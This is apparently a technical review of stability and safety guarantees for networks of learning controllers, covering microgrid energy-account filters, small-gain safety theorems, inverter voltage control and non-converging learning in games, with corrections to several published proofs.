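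The same cancellation works for any network whose coupling has the form ν = Bω and μ = −Bᵀy_ν. Here μ and ω are the lines' inputs and outputs, and B records which line touches which unit. In the passive case, the coupling supplies νᵀy_ν to the units and μᵀω to the lines, and

νᵀy_ν + μᵀω = ωᵀBᵀy_ν − y_νᵀBω = 0

What remains after adding all the storage functions is a sum of losses. In the microgrid these are RI² and GV² for every unit and R_l I_l² for every line. The total therefore cannot rise, and a network that starts near its operating point stays near it. (The storage functions must be zero only at the operating point, which is true of energy in inductors and capacitors.)

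One step of the published argument is wrong as it stands. To show that each filtered unit is dissipative, Kosaraju and colleagues state that the accumulated supply w_n(0) + … + w_n(t−1) is never negative. In the preprint, they call this equivalent to dissipativity. In the journal version, they drop that claim from the definition but still use the inequality in the proof.

Dissipativity guarantees the inequality only when the unit starts with no stored energy. Otherwise, it guarantees only that the accumulated supply is at least −S(x(0)). For example, if an agent with dx/dt = −x + ν starts at x = 1 and ν = 0, its supply is −x², which integrates to −0.5 as the state decays to zero. A unit can therefore violate the inequality while recovering from a disturbance, which is the situation a stability theorem is meant to cover.

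The theorem survives if the account becomes part of the storage function. Dissipativity gives

S(x(t)) − S(x(0)) ≤ Σw_n = Σw_d + Σw̃ = Σw_d − b(t)

so S + b rises by no more than the accumulated w_d. It is never negative because neither part is, and the rest of the proof then works as before, with S + b in place of S.

The repair also shows that credit in the account counts as energy the controller may release later. After a single small disturbance this is harmless, because the credit can't exceed the energy the disturbance added. But a controller could accumulate credit from many small disturbances and use it all at once. In the two-agent example, a balance of 0.5 is enough to push one agent's state from 0 to nearly 1.

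Roboticists know this problem from "energy tanks", which give a robot's controller a stored energy budget and disconnect the controller when the budget runs out. Zanella, Palli and colleagues combine such tanks with reinforcement learning in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023), and warn that a very large starting budget satisfies the formal definition of passivity but permits behaviour that is unstable in practice. Setting η = 0 stops a controller from spending any credit. Capping the account also helps, and the proof still holds because discarding credit only lowers the total.

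Kosaraju and colleagues add conditions under which the network also returns to its operating point. The losses must be strictly positive, the supply function must contain a penalty on the square of the control input, and each subsystem's state must tend to zero when its input and output are zero. The microgrid's supply function has no such penalty on u, so this part of the theorem doesn't cover it. A direct argument shows that the physical circuit does return, because its losses involve every current and voltage and so stop only at the operating point. Adding the penalty could split the permitted actions into two separate ranges, and finding the nearest permitted action would then no longer be an ordinary quadratic program.

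### Any reward, but no safe region

The proof uses only the account's condition, not the rewards, so the guarantee holds even for a reward directly opposed to stability, such as the energy seller's. The seller's accumulated reward is the energy it has put in, which is the negative of its account balance, so the filter keeps that reward at or below zero at all times. Even with a discounted reward, the agent cannot profit by taking energy out first and selling it back, because it loses as much at the start as it can earn later. Its best permitted policy is to do nothing, and the network returns to the origin. The filter can therefore deprive an agent of all the reward it would otherwise have earned.

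The filter does not keep agents in a chosen safe region. If the network with opposite signs starts at (1, 1) and neither agent applies any effort, x₁ rises to 1.08 before it falls, even though the total energy falls throughout. This would violate a requirement that each agent stay between −1 and 1. The energy bound keeps the state within its starting distance from the origin, so these limits hold if that distance is at most 1.

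Conversely, a filter that guards a safe region can add energy. In *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers*, Califano, Zanella and colleagues (2024) derive a formula for the power that such a filter adds or removes. In their clearest example, the safe region contains the states with at least a certain energy. Below that level the filter adds energy, which turns a system without friction into an oscillator. They also prove that a filter preserves stability if it never adds energy near the operating point.

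The two-agent network can have both properties. Suppose the agents do nothing except what their filters require, and the filters enforce the limits −1 and 1. With α(h) = h, agent 1's filter sometimes adds energy. At x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, agent 1's state is rising at 2.1 and the filter permits only 1.5, so it applies an effort of −0.6, which pushes a negative state further from zero. With α(h) = 2h or steeper, the filters act only when a state is moving away from zero, so they only remove energy. The network then stays within its limits and returns to the origin, provided each agent can supply an effort of up to 1.

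### What the parts must be like

The theorem requires every unit to be dissipative before its controller acts. *Voltage control of DC networks* (Cucuzzella, Kosaraju and Scherpen, 2019), the source of the microgrid's parameters, shows how an ordinary load can violate this. Many electronic devices draw constant power, so they take more current when the voltage falls, which lowers the voltage further. Near 380 volts, the usual passivity argument works for a load with a conductance of 0.04 siemens and a 5-kilowatt constant-power part, but fails when that part is 6.5 kilowatts. In the paper's four-unit simulation, a load increase made the argument fail for all four units, but the paper's controller kept the voltages stable by using a different storage function and supply function. Kosaraju and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming loads of constant resistance. For nonlinear systems, dissipativity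 often holds only near an equilibrium, as *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes, so the guarantee may not cover large disturbances.

Digital control adds a problem that affects the microgrid itself. The passivity results of Cucuzzella and colleagues are for continuous time, but the model in Kosaraju and colleagues uses Euler's method, which holds every rate of change constant over a step of length T. Suppose a unit is at its operating point when ν changes. By the next step its voltage has moved by Tν/C, so it has stored energy. But the supply function multiplies ν by the voltage error at the start of the step, which was zero, so the supply for that step is zero. No other storage function solves this, because it would have to be zero at the new state too and would then have to go negative as the load drained the unit.

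The equations in the case study therefore violate the theorem's first assumption for every T. The general cause, as Mattioni, Moreschini and colleagues (2021) explain in *On feedback passivation under sampling*, is that the output does not depend directly on the input. How much this matters depends on T. With the published parameters and a fixed converter setting, unit 1 on its own is stable in continuous time, but under Euler's method its oscillations grow if T exceeds 0.17 milliseconds. *Passivity-Based Analysis of Sampled and Quantized Control Implementations* (2018) likewise finds that shorter sampling times can preserve more of a system's passivity.

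There are several remedies. Mattioni and colleagues restore passivity by redefining the output so that it depends on the input and the sampling period. Zanella and colleagues calculate energy by multiplying a robot's motor torque by the measured change in joint position, which is exact for any step length if the torque is constant during the step. *Globally Stable Discrete Time PID Passivity-based Control of Power Converters* (2025) designs the controller for discrete time from the start and tests it in experiments.

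The connections must not create energy either. They may store it, as the microgrid's lines do, but a delay can prevent the cancellation. In the network with opposite signs, oscillations grow if each agent's state takes more than about 0.30 time units to affect the other, even though both agents are still dissipative. Delays matter most where the agents affect each other through messages.

Losses in the lines can make up for a limited lack of dissipation in the units. In the four-unit ring, the lowest line resistance is 50 milliohms, and the theorem's condition allows δ to be as low as −0.0125 ohms. Each unit may then generate a little energy in response to the current it receives, and the lines will absorb it.

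### What the designer must know

The designer needs to know the supply functions, which is hard when the dynamics are unknown. This is less of a problem in the microgrid, because R and G cancel out of w̃ and the designer only has to know that they aren't negative. In other systems, a wrong supply function can be dangerous. Suppose the designer of the two-agent network believes that each agent naturally loses 3x² and wants it to keep losing at least x². The filter then permits u = 2x. If the true natural loss is only x², each agent now has dx/dt = x + ν, and the network diverges even though both agents pass the filter's check.

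Later work aims to reduce the prior knowledge required. *Distributed Learning of Neural Lyapunov Functions for Large-Scale Networked Dissipative Systems* (2022) uses the dissipativity of the subsystems to learn a Lyapunov function and a stability region for the whole network, and a local controller for each subsystem. *Dissipativity-Based Data-Driven Decentralized Control of Interconnected Systems* (2025) designs decentralised controllers from data.

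The correction must also exist at every step. In the microgrid it always does, because setting the converter to its operating value gives u = 0, which satisfies the condition for any balance. This is an advantage over the filters in the previous section, which sometimes left no permitted action. The advantage is lost if the designer requires more loss than the unit has. For example, if w_d is set to require a loss of 2GV² from a load that dissipates only GV², the condition becomes uI + GV² ≤ ηb. When b = 0, I = 0 and V ≠ 0, no u satisfies it.

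In general w̃ depends on ν, so each agent needs an up-to-date measurement of what its neighbours are sending. An error in that measurement causes an error in the account. The microgrid's filter doesn't need this measurement because it uses only the unit's own converter voltage and current.

A harder requirement is that all agents measure their errors from one common operating point, at which the whole network would stay at rest. If two units use incompatible values, the coupling terms no longer cancel, and their sum can be positive. Cucuzzella and colleagues point out that calculating the current for a desired voltage generally requires full knowledge of the load, which changes whenever customers switch something on.

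Suppose the load at unit 1 rises by 5% and the filter keeps the old operating point. To hold the voltage exactly at its target, the converter must supply 1.5 amperes more and raise its output by 15 millivolts. The filter counts this as energy added at a rate of 0.02 watts and keeps subtracting it from the energy allowance. When the allowance runs out, the filter forces the converter back to its old setting, which leaves a voltage error. The error is tiny here, but it grows with the resistance and the change in load.

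### What the agents must do

Kosaraju and colleagues assume that every learning algorithm converges, and they state the theorem for the final controllers. The proof doesn't need that assumption, because it requires every action to satisfy the account's condition, and the filter can enforce this while the policies are still changing. State stability therefore doesn't depend on learning stability in this method. But the theorem is no reason to expect the policies to settle, because it assumes they do. Other researchers have applied passivity to the learning rules themselves, which is a separate question.

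Every agent must also comply. If the energy seller, agent 1, removes its filter while agent 2 exerts no effort, the network settles at (0.2, −0.4) or (−0.2, 0.4), where agent 1 earns 0.2 per unit of time instead of nothing. Agent 2 ends up twice as far from its target as agent 1 is from its own. As with the robots in the corridor, the owner gains by switching the filter off, and the neighbour suffers most of the harm.

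The network can remain stable despite some non-compliance. If agent 1 instead applies u₁ = kx₁ without any limit, the network is stable as long as k is below 2. For k between 1 and 2, agent 1 would diverge on its own, but agent 2 dissipates enough energy for both. Above 2, the network diverges. Zanella and colleagues describe the same effect for a robot in contact with an object that generates energy. The contact stays stable if the robot dissipates at least as much energy as the object generates.

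### The microgrid simulation

Kosaraju and colleagues tested the method on the ring of four generating units, with target voltages near 380 volts. Each unit learns by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one neural network to choose actions from a continuous range and another to estimate their value. Training converged faster with the energy filter than with DDPG alone, although the researchers caution that this may not be true in general. They then started the ring of trained units near its operating point and raised every load by 5% at 0.05 seconds. The voltages moved slightly, then returned to their targets, and the accounts stayed positive.

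The simulation is weak evidence for the theorem's main claim, that the network is stable even when learners are rewarded for something other than a steady voltage, such as selling as much energy as possible. Every unit's reward in the simulation already favours a steady voltage.

The disturbance was also mild. With the published resistances and load conductances, leaving every converter at its old setting would change the final voltages by less than 0.03 volts. Without a controller, oscillations in an isolated unit would shrink by 63% every 40 to 71 milliseconds. The journal version adds a plot of the voltages under a trained controller without the filter, but its text includes no discussion of the comparison.

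The formula for the account in the case study, equation 38, does not match the paper's own definitions, and the journal version repeats the preprint's mistake. The definitions give b = −ΣuI, but the equation has

b = −Σ(uI − GV²)

The printed formula also lets a controller add as much energy as the load removes. The physical network would still be stable, because the resistances of the units and lines keep removing energy, and the load removes the remaining voltage error once their currents have settled. But the controller could offset all of the load's contribution to damping, which is 71% to 87% of the natural damping in an isolated unit. Both versions also give the voltage difference across each line the opposite sign to the one the proof needs. Reversing the sign restores the cancellation in the proof.

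## Other proofs that rest on limits to coupling

The energy-account proof allows coupling of any strength, provided the connections create no energy. Many connections do, including the one in the symmetric two-agent network with coupling 2. Other proofs limit how strongly agents affect each other relative to how strongly each corrects itself. Each agent's local rule then includes that limit, so setting the rule requires some knowledge of the coupling.

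### Input-to-state safety

An agent that its neighbours disturb may exceed its limit slightly, and the question is by how much. Input-to-state safety bounds the violation by the size of the disturbance. For a barrier function h and a disturbance that never exceeds ‖u‖, it requires that a state starting in the set

h(x) + γ(‖u‖) ≥ 0

never leaves it. The function γ, called the gain, is zero at zero and increases with the disturbance. Lyu, Xu and Hong (2022), in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification under High-Relative-Degree Constraints*, advise designers to add γ(‖u‖) to the controller's safety margin.

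For example, suppose an agent with dx/dt = −x + w must keep x at or above zero. If w never falls below −0.1, neither does x, so the gain is 1.

In a network, one agent's violation disturbs its neighbour, whose own violation then disturbs the first agent. Lyu, Xu and Hong (2020) stated a theorem for two such agents in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems*. If the gains are constants whose product is below 1, the pair is input-to-state safe, because a violation then shrinks each time it goes round the loop.

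Their example is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 0.24x₂ sin(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5u₁³

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 0.16x₁ sin(x₂ − x₁) − 0.5u₂

where both states must stay at or above zero. The gains in the proof are 0.96 and 0.64, with a product of 0.61. These are four times the coupling coefficients, because the proof sets aside a quarter of each agent's self-correction to resist its neighbour, a quarter to resist the outside disturbance and half for recovery. A network can therefore be safe and still fail the test.

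The 2020 theorem does not hold in this form. It measures the neighbour's effect by the absolute value of h, so it allows a neighbour well inside its safe set to do harm. If the example starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 4, where both agents are safe, and there is no outside disturbance, x₁ falls at a rate of 0.73 and reaches about −0.08 before recovering. The theorem implies that x₁ never goes below zero. The 2022 paper avoids the problem by using the neighbour's signed margin, so that a safe neighbour can only help. It also covers constraints that an input affects only through higher derivatives, such as a limit on the position of a cart whose motor sets its acceleration. The cart's starting velocity must then be suitable too.

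### Loops in large networks

Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026), in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, extend the idea to any number of agents. Each agent i has a gain g_ij from each neighbour j. The network is input-to-state safe if, for every loop that visits no agent twice,

g₁₂ × g₂₃ × … × g_r1 < 1.

(Their gains can be nonlinear functions, in which case a trip round the loop must shrink a violation of any size. A further technical assumption limits the hidden effects of the starting state.)

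The earlier theorems restrict the gains whether a neighbour's h is positive or negative, but here the gains matter only when it is negative, which suits controllers that do nothing until something comes close. In practice the designer sets h = 0 some distance before the real danger, so a negative h means a reduced margin and not yet an accident.

Consider a loop with gains of 0.5 and 2:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + w

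dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 2x₁

Both states must again stay at or above zero. The product is exactly 1, so the condition fails. A violation of 0.1 by agent 1 causes a violation of 0.2 by agent 2, which in turn causes a violation of 0.1 by agent 1, so the violations do not shrink. If w stays at −0.1, they grow without limit, eventually by 0.05 per unit of time for agent 1 and 0.1 for agent 2.

If agent 2's gain falls to 1.8, the product of the two gains is 0.9 and the violations level off, but only at 1.0 for agent 1 and 1.8 for agent 2. If agent 2's gain is 1, both level off at 0.2. So a network that only just passes the test can turn a small disturbance into a large violation.

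Neither agent can tell from its own gain whether the loop is safe. Agent 2's gain of 2 is acceptable only if agent 1's is below 0.5. A designer who doesn't know the loops can require every gain to be below 1, but this rules out many safe networks.

When influence runs in only one direction, as in a line of vehicles that each react only to the one ahead, there are no loops, so the condition holds automatically. The violations are bounded but may still be large. With a gain of 1.5 from each vehicle to the next, the tenth vehicle's violation can be 38 times the first's.

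### Robots that push each other away

Wang and colleagues apply their theorem to a controller that engineers had already flown on drones without a proof of its safety. Each robot follows a commanded velocity, and nearby objects repel it as if through springs that only push. When an object is closer than a threshold distance, the repulsion equals a stiffness k times the difference between the threshold and the actual distance. Repulsion between robots is weaker than repulsion from obstacles by a factor λ.

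Several robots could crowd another one into an obstacle, so for N robots the proof requires λ to be below 1/(N + 1). With three robots, their repulsion from each other must be less than a quarter as stiff as their repulsion from obstacles.

The simulation has three robots and ten obstacles at least 2.5 metres apart. The robots must stay 0.5 metres from obstacles and 0.1 metres from each other, with commanded speeds of up to 0.3 metres per second and disturbances of 0.12. With λ = 0.2, the conditions require a stiffness above 8.7. At a stiffness of 9, the robots kept the required distances for the whole 100 seconds.

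When Wang and colleagues cut the spring stiffness to 0.3, the robots came too close to the obstacles. The loop condition still held, because it doesn't depend on stiffness, but the springs were too weak. A robot driven straight at an obstacle at 0.3 metres per second stops only when the spring has shortened by 1 metre, and the repulsion begins only 0.75 metres outside the limit. Keeping violations from growing round a loop is therefore not enough, because the initial violation must also fit within the margin.

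### Limits on a controller's slope

The next proofs concern state stability in electricity distribution networks. Solar panels and batteries connect to these networks through inverters, which can adjust their reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but shifts the voltage. At each step, the inverter at bus i (a connection point) measures its own voltage error v_i and changes its reactive power by u_i(v_i). In a standard linear model, all the errors then change together:

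v(t+1) = v(t) − X u(v(t))

The matrix X records how much each inverter's reactive power moves the voltage at each bus. It is symmetric and positive definite.

Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, give each bus a limit k_i on the slope of its control rule. They prove that the network returns exponentially fast from small disturbances if every u_i is zero at zero error, every slope lies between 0 and k_i, and

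diag(k) ≺ 2X⁻¹,

which means that 2X⁻¹ minus the diagonal matrix of limits is positive definite. With one bus, this reduces to a slope below 2/X. A steeper controller overshoots by more than the error it set out to correct.

Their illustration has two buses, with X = [0.20, −0.16; −0.16, 0.97]. The condition gives these limits:

| How the designer sets the limits | Bus 1 | Bus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bus on its own | 10 | 2.06 |
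| One common limit | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both optimised together | 7.3 | 1.5 |

Suppose the buses use slopes of 9 and 1.9. Either bus alone would shrink its error by at least 15% a step, but together they make the error change sign and grow by 48% a step. The common limit prevents this but restricts bus 1 far more than necessary. Cui and colleagues instead choose the limits with the largest product, which gives the learners a wider range of slopes to choose from.

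The same condition implies more than their theorem states. In the linear model, vᵀX⁻¹v falls at every step, for a disturbance of any size and under any set of controllers that obeys the limits. The voltages therefore return even if the controllers change from one step to the next, as long as the slopes stay above some positive minimum. As in the energy account, the state can be stable while the agents are still learning. Random exploration is an exception because a random action may break the slope rule, so it counts as a disturbance.

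Cui and colleagues use small neural networks built so that their slopes can't exceed the limits. Each bus trains its network on its own voltages and costs, without real-time communication. On a standard 33-bus test network, unconstrained learners learned controllers that made the voltages oscillate widely, while the constrained learners' controllers restored them. The average cost was 0.44 for the best linear controllers, 0.38 for neural networks with a common slope limit and 0.36 for those with optimised limits.

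These figures show that the constraint leaves room for useful learning, but we can't tell how much it reduces performance without a figure for the best stable controllers outside the limits. Cui and colleagues also don't report how often unconstrained training produced an unstable network.

### Steeper rules and smaller steps

Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, consider such slope limits too strict. They let each inverter learn any rule φ_i that never raises reactive power as voltage rises, has a finite slope and stays within the inverter's capacity. The inverter moves only a fraction ε of the way to the rule's output at each step:

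q_i(t+1) = q_i(t) + ε(φ_i(v_i(t)) − q_i(t))

Here q_i is the inverter's reactive power. Yuan and colleagues state that the network returns to a single operating point from any starting state if ε is below both 1 and 2/(‖X‖L + 1)², where ‖X‖ is the largest eigenvalue of X and L is the steepest slope of any rule. With ‖X‖ = 1 and L = 5, the limit on ε is 0.056.

Their proof assumes that XM + MX has no negative eigenvalues, where M is a diagonal matrix of the rules' slopes. This is false for some networks, such as when X = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and only one of the two rules has a non-zero slope. The conclusion is still correct. Measuring distances between voltages with X⁻¹ avoids the faulty step and gives a looser limit of 2/(‖X‖L + 1). In the example this is 0.33, so the inverters can safely move about six times as fast as their limit allows.

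This method allows more freedom in choosing the rule but is slower. Because ε depends on the steepest rule in the network, one owner who installs a very steep rule forces every inverter to take smaller steps.

Both methods need information about X. Cui and colleagues suggest estimating it from smart-meter records, which can arrive as slowly as once a day. Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, remove it from the learning step for linear rules u_i = k_i v_i. They show that each bus can compute how its gain k_i affects a cost for the whole network from its own voltage record alone. In the shortest version, which looks one step ahead, the derivative of the cost is

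−2 v_i(0) v_i(1) + λ_i k_i

where λ_i sets the penalty on large gains. If the error keeps its sign from one step to the next, the first term favours a higher gain. If the sign flips, the controller has overshot and the term favours a lower one. The method works because X is symmetric, and the formula is exact only if outside conditions and all gains stay fixed while the buses record.

The learner must keep k_i within a preset range that leaves a sufficient stability margin, and setting that range still requires some knowledge of the coupling, at least a bound on X. The objective is also shared, so a self-interested bus that minimised only its own voltage error would follow a different derivative, although the range would still constrain it.

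### Symmetric networks and a minimum gain

In the voltage networks, too much correction causes instability. In the two-agent network with coupling 2, the problem is too little. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems*, study self-interested agents in a continuous-time network

dx/dt = Ax + u, with u_i = −k_i x_i.

Each agent chooses its gain k_i between zero and some maximum. The matrix A is symmetric, so any two agents affect each other equally. It is also negative definite, so the network is stable even without control. The gains can only add damping, so the network remains stable for every permitted choice.

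Agent i minimises its expected cost J_i, the integral of x_i² + ρ_i u_i² over all future time, where ρ_i is the price of effort. Jiang and colleagues show that, for random and independent starting states,

J_i = ½(1 + ρ_i k_i²) [(K − A)⁻¹]_ii

where K is the diagonal matrix of gains. This cost is strictly convex in the agent's own gain, so a Nash equilibrium exists. The agent can also find its way downhill without knowing A or the other agents' gains. It should raise k_i when J_i is larger than ρ_i k_i, and lower it when J_i is smaller.

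Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the equilibrium is unique if each agent's own damping exceeds the total strength of the coupling into it. They prove this for two agents whose costs don't include effort, where a higher gain always lowers an agent's cost and so each agent picks its maximum gain. A short argument also proves it for two agents whose costs include effort. If one agent changes its gain and the other makes its best reply, the first agent's best reply to that shifts by less than its original change, so there can't be two equilibria. The conjecture remains unproved for three or more agents whose costs include effort.

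In a five-agent simulation, two different starting points led to almost the same gains. This is weak evidence about coupled agents, because no coupling was stronger than 0.026, while the final gains were between 1 and 4. Each agent ended up within about 3% of the gain it would have chosen alone.

The pair with coupling 2 is symmetric but unstable without control, so not every gain is permitted. Jiang and colleagues note that the stabilising gains still form a convex set and that a minimum gain for each agent is easy to find. For this pair, the network is stable if

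(1 + k₁)(1 + k₂) > 4.

A feedback gain above 1 from each agent is enough here, because the coupling into each agent has a total strength of 2 and the agent's natural damping is 1. In general, an agent's gain should exceed the total strength of its incoming coupling minus its natural damping. If every agent follows this rule, each needs to know only its own incoming coupling.

The rule also gives joint safety. At x₁ = 1, agent 1's own damping and feedback pull its state down at a rate above 2, while agent 2 can push it up at a rate of at most 2 as long as x₂ is within its limits. So neither agent's state can leave the range from −1 to 1, even without a safety filter. As before, this works only if the actuators are strong enough.

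Stability alone would allow an unequal division of work. If k₁ is 0, the network is stable as long as k₂ is above 3, and self-interested agents can end up near such a point. Suppose both agents' costs give effort a weight of ρ = 10. In one Nash equilibrium, both gains are 1.40 and each agent's cost is 14. In another, the gains are 0.12 and 5.15, and the costs are 1.2 and 51.5. The network is stable in both, but in the second, one agent does almost all the stabilising. A minimum gain of 1 changes that equilibrium to gains of 1 and 2.05, with costs of 8 and 20, so the constraint protects one agent from the other as well as the network.

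### Mixed networks

The methods so far assume that every agent has the same kind of property, such as a small gain or a limited slope. A theorem that Mathukumalli Vidyasagar developed allows a mixture. Describe each agent, with input e_i and output y_i, by a quadratic supply function

w_i = Q_i y_i² + 2S_i y_i e_i + R_i e_i²

and let the coupling be e = Hy. Adding up the supply functions gives a single test:

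Q + SH + HᵀS + HᵀRH ≺ 0

where Q, S and R are now diagonal matrices of the agents' numbers. If the test succeeds, the energy of the network's outputs is bounded in terms of the energy of the disturbances. The passivity and small-gain theorems for stability are special cases.

An agent has many valid supply functions, and whether a network passes the test can depend on which one is used. In one example, agent 1 receives 2x₂, agent 2 receives −2x₁, and each agent has a gain of 1. That gain corresponds to the supply function e² − y², which makes the left-hand side +3 for each agent, so the network fails. Each agent also satisfies the supply function ey − y², which gives −1, so the network passes. The small-gain version fails because it uses only the size of the coupling, and the cancellation comes from the opposite signs.

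Jang, LoCicero and Bridgeman (2025), in *Dissipativity-Based Distributed Stability Analysis for Networks with Heterogeneous Nonlinear Agents*, automate the choice of Q, S and R. Each agent analyses its own dynamics and proposes values. The algorithm looks for nearby values that pass the network test, and the agents revise their proposals until the two sets of values match. Agents share these values but not their models, which may be commercial secrets. Analysing the agents separately also takes much less computation. For one standard calculation on linear agents, analysing ten together takes about 100,000 times as long as analysing them one by one, if the usual scaling holds.

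Their basic algorithm still has to solve one matrix inequality for the whole network. A second version splits the inequality among overlapping groups of neighbours, if the network's structure allows it. Both versions rely on honest reports from the agents, so an agent that exaggerated its dissipation could make an unstable network pass the test.

Most earlier distributed methods require every agent to be passive, but Jang and colleagues point out that this is stricter than necessary. The number of non-passive agents a network can tolerate depends on how its agents are connected. For example, suppose several units share a single busbar, so they have the same voltage and the currents into them add up to zero. Each unit consists of a coil and a resistance d_i, which is negative if the unit's controller generates energy in proportion to the square of the current. The coupling terms cancel, and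 the network is stable only if the sum of d_i ν_i² is positive for every set of currents ν_i that add up to zero and are not all zero.

In this class of networks, at most one unit can be non-passive. If two units had negative resistances, a current flowing from one to the other would generate energy in both, and no amount of resistance elsewhere could absorb it. A single unit can have a negative resistance if it is smaller in size than the resistance of all the others in parallel. Two other units of 3 and 6 ohms have a parallel resistance of 2 ohms, so a unit at −1.5 ohms is acceptable, but only if no other unit's owner also chooses a negative resistance.

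### The price of the limits, and new agents

| Method | Local rule | Condition on the network | What somebody must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gains (joint safety) | Keep violations below a set multiple of the neighbours' violations | Product of gains below 1 round every loop | The gains in every loop |
| Repelling robots (joint safety) | Stiff enough repulsion, with λ below 1/(N + 1) | Obstacles far enough apart | Number of robots, obstacle spacing, bounds on speed and disturbance |
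| Slope limits (state stability) | Slope between 0 and k_i | diag(k) ≺ 2X⁻¹ | The matrix X |
| Small steps (state stability) | Non-increasing rule, followed a fraction ε at a time | ε below 1 and 2/(‖X‖L + 1) | Largest eigenvalue of X and the steepest slope |
| Minimum gain (both, for equal limits) | Gain above incoming coupling minus own damping | Every agent complies and has enough effort | Each agent's own incoming coupling |
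| Mixed dissipativity (state stability) | Satisfy an agreed supply function | One matrix inequality | All the connections and supply functions |

These guarantees reduce performance because they cover the worst case. Inverters correct errors more gently or more slowly than they otherwise could, and robots leave more space. A minimum gain instead makes agents exert control effort even when their neighbours cause little disturbance.

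New agents can invalidate a guarantee even if every agent follows the rules. Suppose a third agent joins the symmetric pair, with a coupling of 2 between every two agents. The total coupling into each agent is now 4, so the minimum gain rises from 1 to 3. If all three use a gain of 1.5, which was safe for the pair, a disturbance common to all of them grows by a factor of 4.5 per unit of time. If several inverters connect at practically the same point, where X is 0.2, their slopes must add up to less than 10. A single inverter can have a slope of almost 10, but ten inverters must average less than 1, so each new inverter reduces the slope available to the others. For the robots among obstacles 2.5 metres apart, the lowest stiffness that the proof allows rises from about 6 with three robots to about 42 with six, and the proof doesn't cover a seventh.

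Links that change over time cause similar problems. Jiang and colleagues leave them to future work. Switching a power line changes X and therefore the slope limits. The minimum-gain rule is less affected than most, because weakening or removing a link only lowers the gain an agent needs. A designer could set each gain for the largest number of neighbours the agent might have. With coupling 2 and up to four neighbours, that means a gain above 7, even when the agent has a single neighbour and needs only 1. The energy account requires no such allowance, as long as each new agent and its lines meet that theorem's conditions.

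## Theorems on learning agents that never settle

Most of the control proofs concern controllers that have finished learning, so they assume that learning converges. Game theorists have tested this assumption for decades, and it often fails when agents have separate rewards. In some simple games, common learning rules circle an equilibrium or spiral away from it. In others, no rule in a broad class is guaranteed to reach one.

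### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

Let p and q be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. Player 1's expected score is then 4pq and player 2's is −4pq. Player 1 gains by raising p whenever q is positive, and player 2 gains by lowering q whenever p is positive. If both follow their own gradients at the same time, the updates are

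p ← p + 0.3q

q ← q − 0.3p

where both right-hand sides use the old values. The number 0.3 corresponds to the step size in a simulation by Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*.

Each update multiplies p² + q² by 1.09, so the distance from the equilibrium grows by 4.4%. If the players start at 60% and 50% heads, they circle the equilibrium about once every 22 updates, and each circuit makes their distance from it 2.5 times as large. At the 38th update, player 2's probability of heads would exceed 100%.

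What happens next depends on how the players handle the limit. In Bailey and Piliouras's version, each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and the totals keep growing after the probability has reached 0 or 1. They prove that, unless play starts at the equilibrium, in every round after some point at least one player chooses a side with certainty. The players keep switching sides, but each full cycle takes longer than the last. Their average probabilities still converge to exactly one half, so someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the players had found the equilibrium.

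Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't bring play to the equilibrium. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) studies the limit of infinitely small steps, where play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. It proves that in any game with two players and two actions each, either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to the payoffs of one.

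### Adding a local limit

Suppose each player must now keep its probability of heads between 30% and 70%, and cuts short any update that would leave that range. From the same start, the limit first takes effect at the 17th update. After that, play circles within these limits about once every 22 updates and never stops. The equilibrium is the only point where neither player would move, and play near it always moves away.

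The limit therefore keeps the policies within a known region, but only because the constraint defines that region. It doesn't make them settle.

A limit can make play settle if it excludes the equilibrium. If player 1 must show heads at least 60% of the time, player 2 soon learns to show only tails. Player 1 then drops to 60% and stays there, so the limit that makes play stable also makes player 1 lose 0.2 points a round on average. In the analysis by Singh and colleagues, play converges to a point if the centre of the circles lies outside the permitted box, and can circle for ever if it lies inside.

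### Rules that ignore the other agents' rewards

Gradient learning fails in matching pennies, but other rules succeed there. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether any rule could work in every game if agents don't know each other's rewards. They call a rule uncoupled if it has the form

dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i)

where x contains all the players' current policies and u_i is player i's own reward function. Player i may react to what the others do, but not to why they do it. Most self-interested learners in a network are of this kind. A safety filter doesn't change that unless it uses the neighbours' rewards.

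For some games with a single Nash equilibrium, no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium both in the game itself and in all games close to it. The theorem defines convergence as requiring small deviations from the equilibrium to die out exponentially.

One of the two proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 differently from player 3, and player 3 differently from player 1. At the equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. Suppose only player 3's rewards change, so that one kind of mismatch earns 1.5 instead of 1. At the new equilibrium, player 1 chooses its first action 60% of the time, because its probability has to keep player 3 indifferent between its two actions, and the others stay at 50%.

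A rule that works in the new game must leave player 1 at rest at this point. Player 1's rule doesn't use player 3's rewards, so player 1 must also be at rest there in the original game. The same argument applies to every value of player 1's probability near 50%, so when the other two players are at 50%, player 1 never corrects a small error of its own. By symmetry, the same holds for players 2 and 3. Every diagonal entry is therefore zero in the matrix that describes how small deviations change, and the growth rates add up to zero. They can't all have negative real parts, as convergence would require.

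The proof uses only what happens near the equilibrium. A local safety constraint that doesn't act there leaves the difficulty as it was.

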